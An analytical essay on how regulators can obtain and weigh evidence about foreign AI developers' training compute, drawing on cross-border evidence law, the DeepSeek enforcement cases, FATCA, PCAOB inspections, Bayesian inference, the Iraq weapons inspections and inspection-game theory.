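If a regulator wants training logs from a server abroad, another government controls what the regulator's officials may do there, and it may object even if the developer is willing to cooperate. American analysts had a similar problem when they could not question Curveball.

### Making a rule, ordering evidence and enforcing the order

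A state may be able to regulate conduct abroad without being able to order anyone to produce evidence about it, and it may be able to issue such an order without being able to enforce it. The EU AI Act, as reproduced by ETO AGORA, covers developers that sell in the EU wherever they are based. The Commission can also order such a developer to send documents it keeps outside the EU. But officials normally cannot act on another state's territory without its consent, so a European authority cannot seize a server in Singapore, though it can have a bank account in Frankfurt frozen.

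A foreign company may ignore a regulator's request for information even when the regulator has the legal power to make it. In 2025, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, asked 4chan, an American message board with no British office, for its assessment of the risks from illegal content. British law gave Ofcom the power to ask because people in Britain use the site. 4chan ignored the request and sued Ofcom in an American court. Ofcom fined it £20,000 that October, and 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay.

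### Tools for litigants, prosecutors and regulators

American courts give the parties to a lawsuit broad rights to see each other's documents, in a process called discovery. When the evidence is abroad, a court can also use the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970 to send a letter of request to another member country, whose authorities then collect the evidence.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale et al. v. United States District Court* (1987) settled how the two relate. A light aircraft built by two French state-owned companies had crashed in Iowa, injuring the pilot and a passenger. When the victims' lawyers demanded documents, the companies replied that the Convention was the only lawful way to obtain them and that French law made it a crime to answer in any other way.

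The Court disagreed. It held that the Convention is optional and that an American court can order a company under its jurisdiction to produce evidence from abroad. By five votes to four, it also declined to make litigants try the Convention first, because letters of request can be slow, expensive and less likely to produce the evidence. A judge should instead weigh how important the documents are, how specific the request is, where the information originated, whether it is available another way, and each country's interests.

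The U.S. Supreme Court noted that asking who flew an aircraft's test flights is less intrusive than demanding every design drawing for part of the aircraft. An AI regulator that may need a foreign government's cooperation should therefore keep its requests narrow. A request for a list of the large jobs run on 10,000 chips over 60 days is much easier to defend than a demand for all of a company's logs.

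Discovery helps a regulator only if it sues in an American court. The Hague Evidence Convention covers requests from courts in civil or commercial cases, and many countries would not count a regulator's own inquiry as such a case.

Another route is Section 1782, an American law that lets a federal court order a person or company in its district to give evidence for use in a foreign tribunal, even if the other country offers nothing similar in return. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the European Commission counted as a tribunal in a competition case, and that formal proceedings did not need to have begun. The AI Office could argue that the same applies to a case against an American developer. But the judge may refuse the request, as the lower court eventually did in the Intel case, where the Commission itself had said it did not want the documents.

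The CLOUD Act of 2018 does little for an AI regulator because only criminal investigators with a warrant or similar order can use it to get data. It requires communications and cloud companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. It also allows agreements that let foreign investigators send their orders directly to American companies, and the United States has signed such agreements with Britain and Australia. The EU's e-evidence rules, which began to apply in August 2026, give European judges and prosecutors comparable powers.

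| Tool | Who can use it | Value to an AI regulator |
|---|---|---|
| American discovery | Parties to a lawsuit | Only if the regulator sues in an American court |
| Hague Evidence Convention | Courts in civil or commercial cases | Little before a court case begins |
| Section 1782 | Foreign tribunals and parties interested in their cases | Possible, if the evidence holder is in the United States and the judge agrees |
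| CLOUD Act and EU e-evidence rules | Criminal investigators, prosecutors and judges | None unless the case becomes criminal |
| Request under Article 91 of the AI Act | European Commission | Direct, but the developer may refuse |

More than 120 securities regulators have signed a memorandum, run by the International Organization of Securities Commissions, under which each collects evidence in its own country for the others. An American official investigating a trade in Paris can ask the French regulator for the records instead of trying to enforce an order in France. AI regulators have no such agreement. They could sign one, but most countries don't yet have an AI regulator with the power to collect training records for its own investigations, let alone for a foreign regulator's.

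### Laws that forbid disclosure

Some countries prohibit companies from giving evidence to foreign authorities. France's blocking statute, as the U.S. Supreme Court quotes it, covers economic, commercial, industrial, financial and technical information intended as evidence in foreign "judicial or administrative proceedings", so it applies to regulators as well as courts. If an American agency asked the French developer Mistral for its training logs, Mistral would have to consider whether French law allowed it to reply.

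The Court held that such a statute does not take away an American judge's power to order disclosure. France has seldom enforced its own. In the best-known case, a French court fined a lawyer €10,000 in 2007. A company caught between the two countries therefore usually has more to fear from the American court.

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, is a more serious obstacle. Article 36 forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval. In serious cases the authorities can fine a company up to 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) and revoke its licence. The article doesn't define "law enforcement body", so a cautious company would probably assume that the AI Office is one.

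A developer with a turnover of €5 billion could be fined up to €150 million for refusing the Commission, far more than the Chinese fine. But a developer whose staff and servers are in China could hardly survive losing its licence there.

A developer can also use a blocking law as an excuse. A regulator can test this by asking whether the developer applied for permission to disclose, and when. In the *Aérospatiale* case, the appeals court noted that the record did not show whether the companies had asked the French government, which owned them, for a waiver.

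### Following one request

Suppose the developer in the earlier example sells its model to European customers but has no European office. Its staff and its 10,000 chips are in a country outside the EU. The Commission wants the training logs for all 60 days, including the 37 that the developer has not explained.

1. The Commission establishes that the Act applies, which the European sales make easy.
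2. It sends the request to the developer's authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that the developer has to appoint before it puts a model on the market.
3. The representative hands over the technical documentation it already holds. It doesn't have the logs, so it forwards that part of the request.
4. The developer replies that the law of its own country forbids disclosure. The Commission can narrow the request, ask for proof that the developer sought permission, or offer to read the logs in a place that both governments accept.
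5. If the developer still refuses, the Commission can fine it. National authorities can collect the fine from the developer's European bank accounts or from money that European customers owe it. Courts elsewhere generally won't collect a foreign regulator's fines.
6. As a last resort, the Commission can restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the European market.

At the end of this process, the Commission may have removed the model from sale and still not know what happened on the 37 days.

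The representative makes the early steps much easier. According to the text of Article 54 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission can take any question of compliance to the representative instead of the developer. The representative must check that the documentation exists and that the developer has met its duties. If it has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why.

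A resignation of this kind would give the Commission a valuable tip but leave it without anyone in Europe to write to. The representative may also know little, since it could be a specialist firm with many clients that sees only what each one sends. The Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the developer. Developers of models whose weights anyone can freely download don't need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk.

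A foreign government can no longer stop the regulator from seeing documents that are already in the representative's office. Article 36 of the Chinese law covers data stored in China, not a copy in Vienna. A regulator could therefore ask the developer to deposit more material with the representative in advance, such as an itemised compute report and regular digests of the training logs, which would reveal any later changes to them. China could respond by restricting the export of such records.

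### DeepSeek's reply to Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, tried to question the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, days after its chatbot became popular worldwide. The regulator asked what personal data they collected, from what sources, for what purpose and on what legal basis, and where they stored it. The companies had 20 days to answer (D'Ottavio, *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*).

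The companies behind DeepSeek answered the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, within two days. According to Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), they said that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. They had also removed the app from the Italian app stores. But the website still worked, and it had been accessible from Italy since November 2023, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations*. On 30 January 2025, the Garante called the answer entirely unsatisfactory, ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

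The order did not cut off the service. Longo reports in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that people who had already downloaded the app could keep using it, and that the website remained available. The Garante wrote to an association of internet providers but could not require them to block the site. Italian law allows such blocking for pirated football and illegal betting, but not for breaches of privacy law.

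In May 2025, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection asked DeepSeek to either withdraw its apps from Germany, stop sending users' data to China, or make the transfers lawful. DeepSeek did none of these, so in June the Commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). Neither company removed it, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026).

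Greece's data protection authority made a simpler demand. On 21 May it ordered DeepSeek to appoint a representative in the EU, as privacy law requires, and a week later the company appointed a firm in Vienna. Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators may get faster results by enforcing specific duties that a company has clearly either met or not. However, a representative's address reveals much less than a training log, so the Greek success is weak evidence of how DeepSeek would have responded to a more intrusive request. The American operator of Character.AI also named its EU representative late, one of several breaches for which the Garante fined it €158,000 in July 2026 (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*).

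DeepSeek admitted to South Korea's privacy regulator on 31 January 2025 that it had neglected Korean law when it launched. DeepSeek suspended downloads in the country in February and appointed a local representative. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts to a company in Beijing, and DeepSeek stopped the transfers in April. It resumed downloads on 28 April, ten weeks after suspending them, and the regulator planned further inspections.

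Christakis and Raj attribute the difference mainly to leverage. The Korean regulator had previously ordered a company to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data, so DeepSeek had reason to take the regulator seriously. They also suggest that South Korea mattered more to DeepSeek commercially than any single European country. Italy has more people than South Korea, so population alone doesn't explain the result. They attribute some of the failures in Europe to DeepSeek having fewer than 200 employees while facing a dozen regulators at once.

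DeepSeek later cooperated with a different Italian authority, the competition regulator, which had investigated whether the company adequately warned users that its chatbot could produce false information. The regulator closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek accepted binding commitments (Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026)). DeepSeek agreed to show permanent warnings in Italian and to invest in reducing the problem, and the regulator made no finding of infringement (AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026)). A year earlier, the company had said it did not operate in Italy, but it was apparently willing to comply when this required little more than a line of text under the chat window. The Garante's ban was still in force at the end of January 2026.

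Nobody in these cases demanded complete training logs, and privacy regulators acted country by country. Refusing a Commission request under the AI Act would put access to the whole EU market at risk, so DeepSeek may be more cooperative with the Commission than its answer to Italy suggests.

### Whether developers would leave

AI companies have moved staff and training work across borders, but the best-documented moves had more to do with access to chips and investment than with disclosure. Manus, a company that builds AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in mid-2025 and dismissed much of its Chinese workforce. It cited operational efficiency, while press reports pointed to American limits on investment in Chinese AI and on chip sales. Even after the move, Manus remained subject to Chinese scrutiny. When Meta agreed to buy the company, China's commerce ministry announced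 in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese export rules.

The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres to access NVIDIA chips. Earlier that year, the *Wall Street Journal* described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data. They planned to train a model on rented servers and take it home. A regulator investigating such a run would find the invoices and power records in Malaysia, but the weights and most of the witnesses in China.

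Threats to leave over regulation have been less reliable. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days said it had no plans to leave. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied any such plan and stayed after reaching an agreement with the state's Attorney General.

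Moving its headquarters would do little to help a company avoid the AI Act, and the company could lose employees who don't want to move.

Withholding a product from a country is much cheaper than relocating, so developers can threaten it more credibly. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, gave no rights to companies and individuals based in the EU. Meta had justified a similar restriction in 2024 by saying that European regulation was unpredictable. DeepSeek removed its app from Italian app stores within a day of receiving questions from the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. A regulator should therefore worry less about developers emigrating than about its country losing access to some of their models, which would also reduce the regulator's power to ask questions.

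### How American inspectors got access to Chinese audit files

The United States has overcome a blocking law before by making access to its market conditional on evidence. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. For more than a decade, China refused to let it fully inspect auditors there, citing state secrecy and national sovereignty. A 2013 agreement on sharing documents for investigations did not end this refusal.

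In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which banned trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. At the time, more than 200 Chinese companies worth about $2 trillion had American listings.

In August 2022, the United States and China agreed that the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) could choose which firms and audits to inspect and see complete files. Chinese officials would help arrange access. More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by two firms. In December, the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits.

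The threat worked partly because it was automatic. American officials did not have to decide case by case whether to punish a company, so China could not hope to talk them out of it. But 20 months passed between the law and the agreement, which is longer than many AI models stay on the market. Some companies also avoided the inspections. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. An AI regulator should likewise expect the developers with the most sensitive records to be the most willing to leave its market.

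### Making foreign banks report

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010, requires foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans. If a bank refuses, American payers must withhold 30% of certain payments it receives from the United States, such as interest and dividends.

A bank that received $1 billion a year in such payments would lose $300 million a year by refusing, even if it had only a handful of American customers. Giving up those customers would not avoid the penalty, because it applied to the bank's own investments and those of its other clients. Few large banks could do without American securities.

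Bank secrecy laws were an obstacle, as blocking laws would be for AI. The United States dealt with this by signing agreements with more than 100 governments, so that no bank had to break its own country's law. Under most of these agreements, banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the data on to the United States.

*Transparency and Tax Evasion* (De Simone, Lester and Markle, 2020) estimates that investment held through accounts in tax havens fell by $57 billion to $78 billion after FATCA. It also finds signs that Americans put more money into property and art, which banks do not report. Collecting the data was not enough by itself. The US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported in 2022 that the IRS had spent $574 million on FATCA and could attribute only about $14 million in revenue to enforcing it. The $14 million excludes tax from people who began to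 pay because they expected to be caught.

More than 100 countries have since agreed to exchange bank data automatically every year under a common standard, starting in 2017. *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) estimates that this reduced foreigners' deposits in offshore centres by 11.5%. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates that households still held offshore wealth worth about 10% of world GDP, but that the share escaping tax had fallen from nearly all of it to roughly a quarter over a decade. Both findings can be true, because people can leave money in a haven and start declaring it. The estimate of the untaxed share is less certain, since nobody observes undeclared wealth directly.

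Some of the money moved to countries and assets that the standard did not cover. Casi and colleagues found deposits shifted towards the United States, which has not joined the standard. In *Will We Ever Be Able to Track Offshore Wealth?* (2022), Jeanne Bomare and Ségal Le Guern Herry estimate that the standard led people to put £16 billion to £19 billion into British property between 2013 and 2016. They calculate that property worldwide absorbed about a quarter of the money that left the havens. An agreement to exchange records of large training runs would probably cause similar shifts towards countries that had not joined and work that the records did not cover.

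### When market access is a strong enough lever

A developer deciding whether to answer will compare the cost of disclosure with what it expects to lose by refusing. Suppose it earns €200 million a year in profit from the EU and thinks there is a 40% chance that the Commission would exclude its model. Refusing would then cost it an expected €80 million a year. If disclosure would cost €30 million in legal work and exposed trade secrets, the developer should answer. But if the logs would also prove a violation and lead to a €150 million fine, refusing would be cheaper for the first two years. The threat of losing market access is therefore better at getting evidence from developers with little to hide.

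A small country has less leverage. If the same developer earned €10 million a year there, the expected cost of refusing would be only €4 million. Small countries can act together, as EU members do under the AI Act, or accept evidence that a larger regulator has already obtained.

A regulator has even less leverage when anyone can download and reuse a model's weights, as they can with DeepSeek's R1. Christakis and Raj cite an American government evaluation which found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, despite the bans. A regulator can order a European company to stop offering such a model, but that company has no training logs to hand over. The developer earns nothing directly from most of those downloads, so losing them costs it little.

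A regulator cannot threaten to block sales of a model that its developer uses only internally. The Dutch data protection authority faced a similar problem with Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, which it fined €30.5 million in 2024 for collecting photographs of people's faces from the internet. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the Netherlands or the EU and that European privacy law did not apply to it. If a developer sells other models in Europe, the European Commission has more influence over the company, but it would still need a legal basis for asking about the internal model.

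Following the example of FATCA, a government could use the developer's dependence on something other than customers, which might be advanced chips, rented computing power or foreign investment. For example, it could allow chip exports only to buyers that agree to compute accounting. The United States is in the best position to do this because it already licenses exports of advanced chips. This leverage would weaken as Chinese-made chips improved, and smugglers would still supply some buyers.

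A developer's home government can undermine any of these conditions by retaliating. In February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and regulations aimed at American technology companies. That December, the US Trade Representative named Mistral among several European companies that could face restrictions if the EU did not change its policies. Such threats may make the Commission slower to exclude an American model, and a developer that notices this will lower its estimate of the risk of exclusion. If the developer in the example put that risk at 10% instead of 40%, refusing would have an expected cost of €20 million a year, less than the cost of disclosure.

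American developers have answered questions despite pressure from Washington. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the Commission's formal requests about the summer's breaches. Both companies have many European customers and had already disclosed the breaches publicly, so they had less to lose by replying than a developer with an undeclared training run would.

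## Deciding on incomplete evidence

Suppose the developer with 10,000 chips never hands over the logs for its 37 unexplained days. The Commission then has to decide using the evidence it already has. The hardware estimate is 2.7 times the declared training compute, an employee has reported an undeclared run, and the model performs better than expected for its declared compute. Each of these could have an innocent explanation, so the Commission needs a way to judge how much they prove together.

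### Combining separate signs

The usual method is Bayes' rule, which starts from the odds of a violation before anyone looks at the evidence. If one developer in 20 under-reports its compute, these prior odds are 1 to 19. The regulator then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each sign:

Likelihood ratio = chance of the sign if the developer under-reported ÷ chance of the sign if it was honest

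If 30% of under-reporting developers and 10% of honest ones had a gap as large as 2.7, the gap would have a likelihood ratio of 3. The table uses assumed ratios of 5 for the employee's report and 2 for the unexpected capability.

| Evidence added | Likelihood ratio | Odds of under-reporting | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Discrepancy in the estimates | 3 | 3 to 19 | 14% |
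| Employee's report | 5 | 15 to 19 | 44% |
| Unexpected capability | 2 | 30 to 19 | 61% |

Three fairly weak signs have made a remote possibility probable. But all the inputs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the prior. The same evidence gives a 23% probability that the developer is under-reporting if one developer in 100 does so, and 88% if one in five does. A regulator that audits only developers it already suspects will never learn which prior is right. The Danish tax authority could estimate evasion because it audited people at random. With so few frontier developers, even random audits would give only a rough figure, so a regulator should try several priors and see whether its decision changes.

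Evidence of innocence has a likelihood ratio below 1. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a power meter failed to detect the best-disguised training over a whole day about one time in seven. If the Commission obtained suitable readings for one of the 37 days and found no sign of training, the ratio would be about one seventh, and the probability would fall from 61% to 18%. The readings would be less reassuring if the developer might have spent the time generating attempts for reinforcement learning, which looks like ordinary inference.

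### When the signs share a source

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent, meaning that if the regulator already knew whether the company had under-reported, seeing one sign wouldn't change how likely it thought the others were. Suppose the employee never saw a second training run, but noticed that the company had reserved the chips for 60 days and drew the same conclusion as the regulator. The employee's report would then add no evidence beyond the discrepancy. Without the report's factor of 5, the odds are 6 to 19 and the probability is 24%.

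Two signs can also share an innocent explanation. The developer might have spent the 37 days training a teacher model, which the Commission does not count. That would explain both the extra chip-hours and the surprisingly good student model. Surprisingly good models would then be fairly common among honest developers with a large gap, so the ratio for the capability might be close to 1 instead of 2. That would make the probability about 44%.

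The regulator can reduce this problem by asking how each source got its information. An employee who can name a project folder, for example, has provided a detail that no one could have inferred from the chip reservation.

### Matching the response to the confidence

A regulator does not have to choose between doing nothing and imposing a fine. It can respond as soon as the likely benefit outweighs the likely harm to an honest developer. The lowest probability of a violation that justifies a response is:

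Cost if the developer is honest ÷ (cost if it is honest + benefit if it is not)

| Response | Cost if honest | Benefit if not | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written question | €0.1 million | €5 million | 2% |
| Audit of the cluster's records | €2 million | €10 million | 17% |
| Temporary restriction on the model | €60 million | €40 million | 60% |

With these invented figures, a probability of 61% would barely justify a restriction. But 61% is an overestimate if any of the signs overlap, and at 44% or even 24% the right response is an audit. An audit also produces new evidence, which may settle the question.

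Baker and colleagues suggest a similar escalation for agreements between states. The inspecting side would first ask for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts like those in arms control. It would then investigate the suspicious site or staff more closely and, if necessary, demand more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In an emergency, it could demand that the other side switch off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation, though this could be very expensive for an innocent party.

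Baker and colleagues would also allow a partial penalty, or one imposed with some probability, when the evidence remains ambiguous. Otherwise a state could commit a serious violation through a series of small, doubtful ones. Such penalties would be hard to reconcile with European law, because a court would ask whether the Commission had proved an infringement, whatever the size of the fine.

### Who has to prove what

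In EU competition cases, the Commission must prove that a company broke the law, and the courts give the company the benefit of the doubt. A developer appealing a fine under the AI Act would probably ask for the same treatment. But applying this standard to every decision would let a developer benefit from keeping no records.

An AI regulator could copy how American tax law divides the burden of proof. A taxpayer who claims a deduction normally has to prove that it is justified, and can lose it for lack of a receipt. But to impose the 75% penalty for fraud, the IRS has to prove the fraud by clear and convincing evidence.

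Lawmakers could similarly let the Commission treat the 37 days as training unless the developer showed otherwise. The total would then be about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer would have to meet the duties for models above the threshold. To fine the developer for a false declaration, the Commission would still have to prove that the declaration was false. An honest developer with poor records would therefore have to do extra safety work, but would not be labelled dishonest.

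### What missing records prove

Courts sometimes draw an adverse inference, assuming that missing evidence would have harmed the side that failed to produce it. In American federal courts, under a rule in force since 2015, a judge may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic files were unfavourable to a party only if that party destroyed them to keep them from its opponent. Carelessness can lead to milder measures.

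The likelihood ratio depends on the circumstances. If honest developers routinely delete their logs after a month, missing logs are about as likely from an honest developer as from a dishonest one, and the ratio is close to 1. Suppose instead that the law requires developers to keep logs for five years, and that 2% of honest developers lose them while 40% of dishonest ones destroy them. The ratio would then be 20. A legal duty to keep records therefore makes missing records much stronger evidence of dishonesty.

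Refusing an inspection is usually more suspicious than losing a file, because refusal is a choice. Baker and colleagues note that verifiers could presume that a party refusing to cooperate has broken the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or treat the refusal itself as a violation. But in the DeepSeek and 4chan cases, the companies disputed the regulator's authority, and an innocent company might do the same.

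The main objection to adverse inference is that an honest developer may be unable to prove a negative. Even if it can show what its 10,000 chips were doing, it cannot show that it has no others. Ukraine faces a similar problem with its nuclear material. The European Union reports that the IAEA could not reach its broader conclusion about Ukraine for 2025, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some declared material. The agency found no sign of a proliferation concern. A regulator that treated every unproved claim as a violation would have to find Ukraine in violation because of the effects of the invasion.

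### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

The search for Iraqi weapons before the American-led invasion is the most damaging modern example of inferring the worst from incomplete records. Iraq had previously hidden weapons programmes, and in November 2002 the UN Security Council demanded its immediate and full cooperation. Iraq responded with a declaration of about 12,000 pages.

Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, described the gaps in *An Update on Inspection*, a speech to the Council on 27 January 2003. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document put the number at 13,000. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq also said it had destroyed 8,500 litres of anthrax in 1991, but gave no convincing evidence. It had left out a table showing imports of material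 for growing bacteria and renumbered the pages, apparently on purpose.

Iraqi officials said that no more documents existed and that Iraq should be presumed innocent. Blix would presume neither guilt nor innocence. He told the Council that "presumptions do not solve the problem" and listed budgets, shipping papers and former staff that could still provide evidence.

American officials used the report to support their case against Iraq, as RFE/RL (2003) reported the next day. In February, the month before the invasion began, Blix warned the Council not to conclude that the missing weapons existed. By then, inspectors had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites and found only a small number of empty chemical munitions, according to UN News' *No illicit weapons found so far but more 'credible' proof from Iraq* (2003).

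The Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq afterwards, found a few old, abandoned chemical munitions but no stockpile. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and found no credible sign that production had resumed. Even with control of the country and access to captured officials, the group could not resolve every question. According to RFE/RL, its head, Charles Duelfer, told the Senate in 2004 that he believed no hidden stocks remained but could not answer everything about them.

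A country that had secretly destroyed its weapons and kept poor records would have had incomplete accounts of their destruction, as would a country still hiding them. The gaps were therefore weak evidence of hidden weapons, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Many of the gaps also had the same cause, so a long list of them was not much stronger evidence than a short one.

The fruitless inspections, however, should have reduced suspicion. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure that Iraq had a stockpile and thought that inspectors would have had a 60% chance of finding some of it. Finding nothing would have a likelihood ratio of 0.4, which lowers the probability to 78%. That is still high, but the analyst should have become less certain as the inspections continued.

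A CIA review quoted in PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012) found that analysts had not spent enough time considering whether Iraq had changed. Most of what Iraq was saying by the end of 1995 was accurate, but its conduct made the analysts' mistake easier to make. Two types of missile had flown further than the permitted 150 kilometres. By late January 2003, inspectors had asked to interview 11 people in Baghdad, and all of them would speak only at Iraq's monitoring directorate or with an Iraqi official present. According to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, officials acted as if they had something to hide even after Saddam Hussein ordered full cooperation in 1995.

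When Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had hidden missiles and later destroyed them, the UN could not verify the destruction and became more suspicious, according to the Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent*. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes a government that expected sanctions to continue whether it revealed more or kept denying. An AI regulator can give developers a reason to admit false declarations by charging a much lower fine to those that correct them before an investigation begins. It can also ask developers to let an inspector witness the deletion of weights or logs that may matter later.

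### How nuclear inspectors reach a conclusion about a whole state

IAEA inspectors also have to judge whether a state is hiding anything, and the agency has a formal procedure that allows for doubt. According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, the agency must first do enough inspection work, evaluate all the relevant information it has about the state, and address any anomalies. It can then conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, conclude this only for the declared material, or draw no conclusion.

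Reaching no conclusion is different from finding a violation. The IAEA reported that it drew no conclusion about 15 states in 2024 because they had an outdated type of agreement. Even its most favourable conclusion is based on finding no indication of undeclared activity. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes the aim as credible assurance, because absolute assurance is impossible.

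*IAEA Safeguards*, by Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues, explains how inspectors decide what to look for. Inspectors identify every technically feasible route by which a state could obtain material for a bomb, and aim to detect each step. In one example, a state with a uranium plant and a research reactor might divert uranium, secretly make it into targets, irradiate them in the reactor and extract plutonium. Inspectors can check the two declared sites in the usual way, but they rely on methods such as environmental sampling and the analysis of published research to detect the hidden steps.

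A separate group evaluates each state and writes a report. Other staff review the report, and a departmental committee then makes a recommendation to the Director General. This makes it harder for one analyst's suspicion to become the agency's conclusion. But Hibbs and colleagues say that outsiders know too little about how the groups work or how the agency measures its success at finding undeclared activity. Some states have also worried that information from other governments could politically bias the conclusions.

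An AI regulator could use the same three outcomes and analyse each route to an undeclared model, such as an unregistered data centre or a mislabelled job in a known one. Its assurance about hidden sites would be weak at first. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that researchers can trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It estimates that further tracing would still leave around a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s in one cluster running at 40% utilisation, they could reach the EU's threshold in about seven hours. Whether or not such a cluster exists, a regulator could not honestly certify that hidden training was impossible.

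### When cheating pays

A regulator also has to consider how its decisions will affect developers it never investigates. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker analysed crime as a choice in which an offender weighs the gain against the expected punishment. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the idea to tax evasion in 1972. In its simplest form, punishment deters a violation if:

Chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

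The AI Act's maximum fine for most developers is 3% of turnover, which is €300 million for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion. A 10% chance of paying that fine has an expected cost of €30 million. If hiding a training run let the developer release a model a month earlier and earn an extra €100 million, the chance of detection would have to exceed one in three to deter it. If the gain were more than €300 million, even certain detection would not be enough unless the developer also risked something else, such as losing the European market.

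"Detection" here has to include proving the violation. If there is a 50% chance that the regulator investigates, a 40% chance that it then finds the evidence and a 50% chance that the evidence survives an appeal, the developer faces only a 10% chance of a fine.

Accepting weaker evidence can reduce deterrence, because fining honest developers reduces the advantage of being honest. Suppose the fine is 3% of turnover and a cheat has a 10% chance of being fined. Cheating then adds 0.3% of turnover to a developer's expected fines if honest developers are never fined, but only 0.18% if they have a 4% chance of being fined. Iraq's leaders had little reason to cooperate because they expected sanctions whether or not they did.

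A regulator can also deter cheating by making it more expensive. The best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested required 93% more compute. At $2 per chip-hour, disguising the 9 million unexplained chip-hours this way would cost the developer almost $17 million in extra compute, even without a fine.

### Why audits should be unpredictable

Becker's condition treats the chance of detection as fixed, but the regulator chooses whom to audit and developers respond. Inspection games, which mathematicians began to study for arms control in the 1960s, model both sides' choices.

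Suppose a developer would earn €30 million by cheating, the fine is €300 million, and an audit has a 50% chance of proving a violation if there is one. Cheating pays if the chance of an audit is below 20%. If an audit costs the regulator €1 million and proving a violation is worth €20 million to it, auditing is worthwhile only if the regulator thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the developer is cheating.

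No predictable policy is stable under these conditions. If the regulator always audited, developers would stop cheating and the audits would waste money. If it then stopped auditing, developers would have a reason to cheat again. The only stable outcome is for the regulator to audit 20% of developers at random and for each developer to cheat 10% of the time. A fixed schedule would not work, because a developer that knew its next audit was three years away could cheat until then.

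Doubling the fine in this model would not reduce cheating in the long run. The regulator could deter developers with half as many audits, so it would cut the audit rate from 20% to 10%, and developers would still cheat 10% of the time. Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector can do better by committing to a policy. For example, a law could require the regulator to audit slightly more than 20% of developers every year, however few violations it had found recently. Developers would then lose by cheating on average, although real developers might still cheat if they misjudged the odds or expected to deceive the auditors.

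### How taxpayers respond to the threat of an audit

Tax authorities have tested the theory by sending letters to randomly chosen taxpayers. In the Danish experiment, some letters gave the chance of an audit as 50% and others as 100%. The 100% letters had a larger effect on the income people declared, as Becker's condition would predict.

Companies may not weigh the probability of an audit carefully. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Marcelo Bérgolo and colleagues sent letters to more than 20,000 firms in Uruguay. Some of the letters stated the probability of an audit. Firms that received information about audits paid more tax, but the size of the probability made little difference. A frontier developer with a large legal department would probably study the odds more closely than a small Uruguayan firm.

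The threat of an audit can lead wealthy taxpayers with professional advisers to report less tax. In 1995, Minnesota told 1,724 people that it would closely examine their next tax returns. Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian found in 2001 that people on low and middle incomes had responded by reporting more tax than a comparison group, but people on high incomes had reported less. The economists suggested that rich people expected an audit to be a negotiation and began with a low offer. A developer might likewise declare the lowest compute figure it could defend and leave the regulator to argue for a higher one.

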